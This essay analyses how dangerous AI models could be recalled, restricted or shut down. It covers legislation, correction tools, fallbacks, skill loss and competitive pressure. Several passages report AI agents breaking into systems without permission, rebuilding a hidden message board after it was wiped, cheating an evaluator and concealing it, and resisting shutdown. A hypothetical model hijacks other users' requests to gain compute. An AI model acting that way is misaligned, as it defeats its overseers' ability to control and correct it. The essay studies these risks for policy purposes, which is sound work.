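This power can be used only against a catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. GPT-4o's flattery would not have qualified, nor would most of the offences on Russell's list.

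The procedure would fix several faults in the Fable order. Alex Stamos had complained that Anthropic, unlike Boeing, had no written standard to meet. Under the bill, an order must state what would end it and describe any correction that would be enough. It can also cover the developer's internal use, where a dangerous model could still do harm after the public loses access. But courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it. The restrictions on Fable lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this bill could end before a judge reviewed it.

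An order under the bill would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. A stranger running a downloaded copy would not clearly be in any of these groups. The order also would not automatically cover a model already trained on the dangerous model's outputs, so the Secretary would have to name that model separately.

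An order must include a timetable for compliance but doesn't have to include a plan for customers. The Secretary could soften the effect by restricting only some users or purposes, for example by exempting hospitals. That might be a good compromise if the danger came from deliberate misuse by a few people, but it would be a poor one if the model itself were misaligned, because the hospitals would still be running it.

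### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and there are now two stronger proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This could reduce the need for recalls, but approval can't catch a fault that appears only in use, as with the 737 MAX, which the FAA had approved. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators might learn of a fault earlier than an outside regulator, but most of the draft's measures would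 take 18 months to start.

### Five kinds of correction

Developers must still decide how to carry out a legal order, and they may need to act before any regulator does. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a set of tools for this, borrowing much of it from cybersecurity, where companies plan for break-ins that their defences fail to stop.

| Correction | What the developer does | Closest example |
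|---|---|---|
| Restricting users | Blocks some users, or admits only an approved list | Mythos 5 returned to approved organisations first |
| Limiting frequency | Caps requests, users or applications | Routine limits on requests |
| Restricting capabilities | Filters outputs, shortens the model's working memory or limits its autonomy | Fable 5's added classifier |
| Restricting uses | Forbids high-stakes applications or cuts off outside tools | Anthropic's two contract limits on military use |
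| Shutdown | Removes the model from the market, cuts its power, destroys it or bars its return pending independent review | Fable 5 in June 2026 |

A developer whose only option is a complete shutdown will hesitate to use it on uncertain evidence. With smaller steps available, the developer can start with one that causes little disruption and go further if evidence of harm grows. The FAA could have taken a similar intermediate step after the Lion Air crash by holding back new aircraft.

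O'Brien and colleagues want developers to write down, before an incident, what would trigger each correction and who may order it. They cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any production line worker can pull to stop the line. Customers whose work affects safety should agree on a fallback in advance, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The contract should require this fallback and allow the developer to make corrections. It should also relax any uptime guarantee, since the developer might otherwise feel pressure to restore a dangerous model.

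One of their imagined incidents shows how much depends on details. A user asks a model to develop an antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the model intercepts other customers' requests and replaces them with its own. Soon 15% of requests get unrelated answers, and an hour later 30% do. The company has set its service to suspend access for most customers when users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory.

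But people see only about a tenth of the bad answers, because the rest go to other software. If the company counts complaints as a share of all answers, a 15% rate of bad answers produces a complaint rate of at most 1.5%. Complaints would not reach the limit until at least 30% of answers were bad, so the safeguard would trigger late even if it worked as designed. In the story, the night team identifies the hack by 5 a.m. and shuts the model down without waking the chief executive, because the plan already gives the team that authority.

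The company then declines to bring back an earlier model until it knows whether that model would do the same. Rollback is less dependable for AI than it was for Airbus, which could trust its previous software because the fault had arrived with the update. Successive AI models from one developer often share data and training methods, so an undetected fault in the newest may also be in the older ones.

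### Why dependence makes companies hesitate

O'Brien and colleagues warn that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more customers build on them. They point to two early withdrawals that were easy. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because its output was toxic, and Meta removed Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it.

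As dependence on a model grows, more people have a reason to object to its withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues mention customers, shareholders and possibly regulators. A regulator responsible for hospitals or electricity may want the model to keep running while another wants it stopped. For military systems, NSPM-11 already prohibits vendors from disabling a model without the government's approval.

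Their remedies are meant to make withdrawal cheaper for the company. It can agree on refund terms in advance and offer a substitute so that customers have less reason to leave. Developers could also pool the risk, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, and compensate a member that has to pull a model. The pool would need rules to keep careful members from having to cover careless members' losses. Insurance would help with the developer's lost revenue, but it wouldn't restore service to a customer whose dispatch system relied on the model.

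### Deprecation, rollback and suspension in 2026

Developers routinely withdraw models, usually because they have better ones. They normally deprecate a model first, announcing a retirement date and telling customers what to use instead. Anthropic's published policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before removing GPT-4o in February 2026.

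These periods are probably long enough for a customer who can change one setting and check the results, but they would have been too short for the Pentagon, which took seven months. Frequent retirements can also make withdrawal easier, because customers who have to switch models every year or so are likely to keep their software easier to move. A customer who has used the same model for five years may have forgotten how to switch.

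A developer can roll back to an earlier model only if it has kept that model. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Returning a stored model to service also requires computers to run it and customer software that works with it.

Suspension is the emergency form of withdrawal, and the main example is the suspension of Fable. Opus 4.8 was a convenient fallback partly because it could do most of what Fable could, including the security work that had alarmed the government. A substitute that meets users' needs may also be capable enough to help attackers.

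### What remains after a shutdown

Retirement notices deal with the move to a new model. They say little about the old model's effects on the organisation that used it. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses that phrase for what persists after an AI system is gone, and divides it into six kinds:

- People trust the organisation less.
- Nobody has accepted responsibility for the failure.
- Staff have lost the skill to do the work themselves.
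- The system's mistakes remain in the records.
- Procedures still follow the system's categories.
- People whom the system treated unfairly are still worse off.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is Frimpong's better example. From 2013 to 2019 the tax authority used an algorithm that flagged possible fraud and treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021. In 2021, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

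This is strong evidence that harm can outlast a system, but weaker evidence about the other kinds of debris, because officials' own harsh decisions did much of the damage. Frimpong's other example is a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned after it learned to mark down applications containing the word "women's". Frimpong acknowledges that nobody has shown whether the tool affected Amazon's later hiring, and considers this lack of information part of the problem.

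The proposed remedy is a decommissioning checklist. An organisation would preserve a record of the decisions the system influenced, investigate what went wrong, repair the harm, let people challenge past decisions and make someone responsible for the remaining work. Frimpong expects organisations to adopt it only if regulators or purchasing rules require it and the law protects staff who report problems. That seems right, because a company that has just withdrawn an embarrassing system has little reason to look for more damage.

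If the developer of a general-purpose model discovered that the model had been inserting subtle flaws into the programs it wrote, switching it off would leave those programs running, much as CFCs remain in old refrigerators. The programs would be harder to recognise than refrigerators, and customers could search for them only if they had recorded which code the model wrote.

### How much of this has been tested

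Developers have used most of the individual tools. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting deployed AI models and found that the technology for 15 was already in commercial use. But the ratings were made on the assumption that whoever runs the model cooperates. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a capable, uncooperative state, and found that retraining a model can remove its built-in controls.

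Cloud companies could provide a second means of control, because most large-scale AI use runs on their computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies help trace a harmful model and cut it off, even if it is an open-weight model with no developer in charge. This would not stop someone with enough computers of their own, but it could limit how widely a dangerous copy was used.

The legal powers have been tested less. Export controls removed Fable, but the company involved cooperated. None of the withdrawals in the earlier cases used the AI Act's power over general-purpose models, and the American emergency orders have only been proposed.

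The fallback is the least tested part of these preparations. Customers had barely begun to use Fable, few people still chose GPT-4o when it was finally removed, and the Pentagon kept Claude running during its move. No developer has yet had to switch off, without warning, a model that hospitals or power companies had built into their daily work for years.

A developer could find out more fairly easily by agreeing with such customers to cut off their access for an hour at a quiet time and seeing which fallbacks failed. Delta did not learn how slowly its crew-scheduling system recovered until thousands of passengers were already waiting.

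## Whether the conditions will hold for AI

A hospital that lost one AI model could probably switch to a rival's the next day. If every available model had the same dangerous flaw, the hospital would have to rely on its own staff, who might be out of practice. People who say society could easily withdraw a dangerous AI system tend to have the first situation in mind, while those who disagree tend to have the second. The two groups also disagree about how quickly dependence on AI is growing and whether an AI system might resist removal.

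### Reasons for optimism

Only a few companies build the strongest models, and they run them in very expensive data centres. Governments had a similar advantage with CFCs, which only a few companies made. A hosted model is even easier to control, since switching it off also ends its use.

That control may not keep a capability out of circulation for long, because open models soon catch up. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restricting a model gains governments at most a few months. They say governments should put their effort into defences, for example by helping hospitals and power grid operators find flaws in their own software.

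Substitutes are also plentiful, and switching to them is getting cheaper. Even *Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay very pessimistic about shutting AI down, accepts that AI can now do much of the work of converting old data and rebuilding software. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, published the essay as its author's own view.

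The essay treats easy switching as worrying because it lets everyone move to the strongest model as soon as it appears. A company that can change models in a day can drop a bad one quickly, but it can also adopt one before anyone has had time to discover that it is bad.

### Is adoption slow?

Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be plenty of time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. New methods may arrive quickly, but companies must turn them into products, and organisations must change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

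"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. It cites a review of about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which found that most still relied on decades-old statistics. A more complex tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in tests but didn't help predict new cases.

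Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many expensive mistakes to be worth using. They think human work will increasingly consist of supervising AI. Engineers can add fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, which stop it when it crosses a set limit. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have time to prepare fallbacks before they depend heavily on AI.

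The AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. Hospitals may still lack a good AI tool for sepsis, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It says they mostly did so without going through their institutions.

That figure does not show how much the doctors relied on ChatGPT. Informal use is also fairly easy to give up, because no hospital has reorganised around it. But a hospital that doesn't know which decisions its doctors check with a chatbot cannot plan a fallback for those decisions. The Pentagon had a similar problem when it had to ask its contractors how much they used Claude.

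Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, though for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that the evidence supports both views, since people have adopted AI unusually fast but its effects have not shown up in the economy as a whole.

Military use, such as the Pentagon's wartime use of Claude, is an exception to the slow adoption of AI in dangerous work. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so this doesn't refute them, but their reassurance doesn't cover one of the places where a dangerous model would be hardest to remove.

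### "We can just shut it down"

The MIRI essay argues that people will give AI control of important systems willingly, so a dangerous system would not have to seize anything. The argument has five steps:

1. Organisations adopt AI because it works. In 2016, for example, Google used AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. Such a gain soon becomes the baseline, and people build new systems that assume it.
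2. Users connect each stronger model to their tools and data almost at once. The first model able to threaten humanity will be about the most capable one available, so it will probably already be running much of the economy.
3. Competition punishes caution. If two investment firms have equally good AI, the one that studies every recommendation will make fewer trades, and less money, than the one that follows them blindly.
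4. Going back costs lives. If AI has let a hospital save 200 patients a week instead of 100, removing it means losing 100 patients whom the hospital could have saved.
5. A shutdown needs broad agreement, but no authority has the trust of all political camps and countries. Some respectable experts will always say that one more step is safe.

The essay concludes that "we can just shut it down" is a fabricated option. Servers have power switches, but expecting people to agree to use them in time is unrealistic.

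The first two steps describe much commercial use well, but "at once" is too strong for places like the Pentagon, where a new model has to pass security reviews. The essay also said in March 2025 that advanced AI had nothing like an off switch, and that it was unclear what would happen if a president ordered every AI company to shut down. The withdrawal of Fable 5 fifteen months later showed that one developer could switch off a model quickly, but it is weak evidence of how an order to every company would work out.

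The third step relies on the convenient example of fast trading, which is profitable and where a bad trade loses only money. In self-driving cars, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, the more cautious company did better. Cruise expanded more aggressively than Waymo and had a worse safety record. It fell behind partly because it lost its licence, and it was due to close in 2025. Crashes are easy to see, and regulators could punish the company responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition has worked much less well where harm is hard to trace, as with social media.

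The hospital in the fourth step seems to have only two choices, the best AI or none. Suppose an older model would let it save 190 patients a week. Withdrawing the newest model would then lead to ten extra deaths a week rather than 100, which might be acceptable if it removed a serious danger. There would be 100 extra deaths only if no other AI were safe to use. In that case the essay's figure may even be too low, because a hospital that has relied on AI for years may no longer be able to save the 100 patients a week it saved before AI.

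### The blackout for Thomas Edison

The MIRI essay uses the death of Thomas Edison in 1931 to show how hard it is to agree on a shutdown. By its account, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute, but critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars in lost output and endanger lives. President Herbert Hoover led a voluntary minute of dimmed lights instead. The essay suggests that if Americans would not accept two minutes without power to honor a national hero, they would hardly accept days of disruption over a danger many of them did not believe in.

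Hoover gave a simpler explanation at the time. In his *Statement on a National Tribute to Thomas Alva Edison* (1931), he said hundreds of citizens had suggested a tribute. He had looked into turning off the generators and found that it would be a "great peril to life", because fire protection, water supplies, lifts and hospitals needed electricity. He did not mention two minutes or lost output. He asked people to turn off their own lights for a minute at 10 p.m. Eastern Time, and households across the country did so, according to American Heritage's *Greatest Inventor Dies*.

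The episode therefore supports the fourth step of the argument better than the fifth. Hoover rejected the blackout because people would have died, and he was right to, since the tribute would not have protected anyone. Nothing in his statement suggests that Americans distrusted him. When he asked them to do something harmless, they cooperated at a day's notice, turning off what they could spare and leaving the hospitals running. It would also be sensible to begin withdrawing an AI model from the uses people can spare while keeping it running in hospitals, provided that it is not dangerous there.

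Countries decided separately to ground the 737 MAX, so a withdrawal does not always require universal trust. But a country that kept flying the MAX would mainly have endangered its own passengers, while one that kept running a dangerous AI model could endanger everyone. Withdrawing such a model would therefore require much wider agreement.

### One model or a whole class

A permanent withdrawal probably depends most on having an accepted substitute, and a rival model can serve as a substitute only if it does not have the same fault. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, airlines could still fly thousands of other aircraft. They would have had almost none if the fault had been common to all jet engines.

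Different companies build AI models with similar designs, data and training methods, and sometimes train one model on another's outputs. Suppose a hospital can choose between three models, each with a 10% chance of having a certain dangerous flaw. If the flaws arise independently, the chance that all three models have it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If the flaw comes from a training method that all three developers use, the chance could be close to 1 in 10.

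The incidents of summer 2026 are a reason to take shared flaws seriously. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions between May and July and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems without permission. The circumstances differed, so the incidents may not have had a common cause, but a customer alarmed by OpenAI's models could not have assumed that Anthropic's were safe.

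The order against Fable 5 raised the same problem. If the weakness was as common as Anthropic said, a consistent order would have covered other models too, including some that Fable's users switched to.

How much people lose by withdrawing a whole class of AI systems depends on which shared trait makes them dangerous. If the danger comes from very high capability, people can go back to older, weaker models and lose perhaps a year or two of progress. If it comes from the way developers train nearly all large models, older versions may have the same flaw, and the only fallbacks may be ordinary software and human work.

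Leaded petrol and CFCs are the closest precedents for withdrawing a class of AI systems, because governments had to act against every producer. Both phase-outs took years, even with workable substitutes.

A safe rival also needs enough computers to serve the withdrawn model's customers. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* that rising demand is already leading to a shortage of computing power. The withdrawn model's data centres could run a different model, but their owner would need a safe one and might have to license it from a competitor.

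### Would human skills survive?

People can take work back from AI only if they can still do it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. After introducing it, the clinics used it only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

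The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). That would mean 60 fewer patients with a detected growth for every 1,000 examined, though the margin of error runs from 16 to 105. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

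The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have rushed, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist's review of the study, adds that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the statistical adjustments did not remove.

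The results with AI turned on are also a reason for caution. Doctors using AI in the second period found growths in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% without it in the first. Yet Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. Perhaps the doctors had become so much less attentive that AI could not make up for it. It seems at least as likely that fewer of the later patients had growths.

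If the effect is real, three months is a very short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without AI. Their attention might recover quickly if the AI were permanently withdrawn, but nobody has tested this. The study also doesn't cover doctors who trained with AI from the start. They may never have learned the skill, in which case paying more attention would not be enough.

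Regular practice may not be enough to preserve skills. After the clinics introduced AI, doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, but their detection rate fell. An organisation that wants its staff as a fallback should therefore measure how well they work without AI, as these clinics could.

### Ambiguous evidence and little time

The warning signs of a misaligned model might be much less obvious than a plane crash or an exploding airbag. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

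Experts would probably disagree even if they had the same evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such probabilities as baseless and call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They also argue that a state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They expect experts to remain divided, and the MIRI essay makes the same prediction, though it has very little else in common with their views. A government that waits for consensus may therefore never act. The countries that limited CFCs in 1987, by contrast, acted before scientists had proved what was causing the ozone hole.

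A developer may also have reasons to withhold information. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that executives who find a dangerous capability in a new model might hesitate to tell a government that responds to bad news with improvised bans. Officials would then regulate only the dangers they happened to hear about.

The speed of AI progress makes delay more dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. There is no agreed way to measure either, but the idea is useful because it shows that control can improve every year and still fall behind AI capabilities.

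Stock exchanges deal with the speed of trading by deciding in advance when to stop it. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, they adopted new circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. AI companies could set similar limits, for example by suspending a model after a set number of unauthorised actions until someone has investigated. But misalignment has no single public measure like a share price, and a model might behave well on whatever its developer chose to count.

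### Competitors who keep going

A company can withdraw its own model but not its rivals'. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the heads of leading AI companies said in September 2026 that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

Investors add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. These agreements would matter a great deal if a withdrawal left the computers idle, but they may matter little if a company has to withdraw only one model, because the same computers can run another.

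Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried, because regulators have dealt with races to cut corners on safety before. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners all competed at the expense of safety until regulators made them bear more of the cost of the harm they caused. Narayanan and Kapoor see no clear reason for countries to race either, because a country that tolerates accidents mostly harms itself. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never produced an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons.

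The comparison works for an AI system that makes mistakes in a local hospital, but less well for one that can act over the internet. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and a national border would not have stopped them. A country has less reason to withdraw a system if much of the harm can fall on other countries.

Rival states have sometimes managed to check on each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But copies of an AI model are much easier to hide than missiles. The treaty on CFCs used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. This might work for AI if the countries that joined controlled something the others needed, such as advanced chips.

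### A product that resists removal

The most important difference between AI and the older technologies is that a capable misaligned AI system might act to prevent its own removal, which no airbag or chemical has ever done.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, written by forty experts, found that some AI systems had already resisted human attempts to shut them down, according to the news outlet Rudaw. During the 2026 tests, OpenAI's agents communicated through a message board that they had made without permission. OpenAI wiped it, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. They had also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agents wanted to survive, since they may just have found the message board useful for their tasks, but their behavior still made them harder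 to control.

An AI system that resisted withdrawal could undermine several of the conditions for it at once. A system that hid its faults during tests would delay the discovery of harm. A hosted model that copied itself to computers outside its developer's control would become as hard to recall as one with published weights. A system might also persuade users or officials to defend it. GPT-4o's users campaigned for its return without any known encouragement from the model, so a system that sought support might gain a lot of it.

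Regulators have experience with concealment by companies, but not by the products themselves. Boeing withheld the results of a worrying simulator session, and Takata deceived carmakers about its airbags. A company has executives whom a court can punish, and it may come to support withdrawing its product if it can sell a substitute, as DuPont did. Neither incentive would obviously work on a misaligned AI system, even if its developer wanted to remove it.

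Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system would ever gain much power, because organisations try a system on less important decisions before trusting it with important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws on the way, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it had any real power. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and expect developers to detect it by using other AI systems and by examining what happens inside a model.

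That process should catch systems that misbehave whenever they can. It is less likely to catch a system that behaves well until it has more power, which is the case that worries MIRI. The OpenAI incident partly supports both sides, because people discovered and stopped the agents' behaviour, but only about two months after the first signs.

People could also lose the ability to withdraw AI even if no system resists. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses work by Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that many small changes could leave people unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that people give up control gradually by delegating one task after another.

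### What is still a choice

If people are giving control away through ordinary decisions, they can still make some of those decisions differently. Nobody can recall weights that are already public, and no one organisation can make its rivals stop or ensure that evidence of harm will be clear. But several of the other conditions remain open:

- **Access.** Developers and customers can give a model only the permissions it needs for a task, and design its actions so that people can reverse them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend both. This would limit what a faulty model could do before its withdrawal and what people would have to repair afterwards.
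- **Variety.** Hospitals, power companies and armies can keep a second model ready. It will be a better fallback if its developer trained it differently, which customers can only judge if developers tell them enough about their methods.
- **Human skill.** Organisations can decide which tasks their staff must still be able to do, and test them without AI.
- **Authority to stop.** Rosenbacke and colleagues want each organisation to name the person who can stop a system, say when that arrangement took effect, publish figures on how often challenges changed a decision, and show that someone has used or tested the stop. One company could publish this without waiting for its competitors. An honest admission that it had never tested its stop would also be useful.

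Some of these choices conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and open-weight models because having many independent suppliers makes society less vulnerable to a failure in any one of them. They acknowledge that the same policy could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Having more suppliers makes it easier to withdraw one model, but more companies would have to stop if a whole class of models proved dangerous. A partial compromise would be several hosted models from companies that use different training methods. Customers could then move to another model if one failed, and each developer could still shut its own model down.
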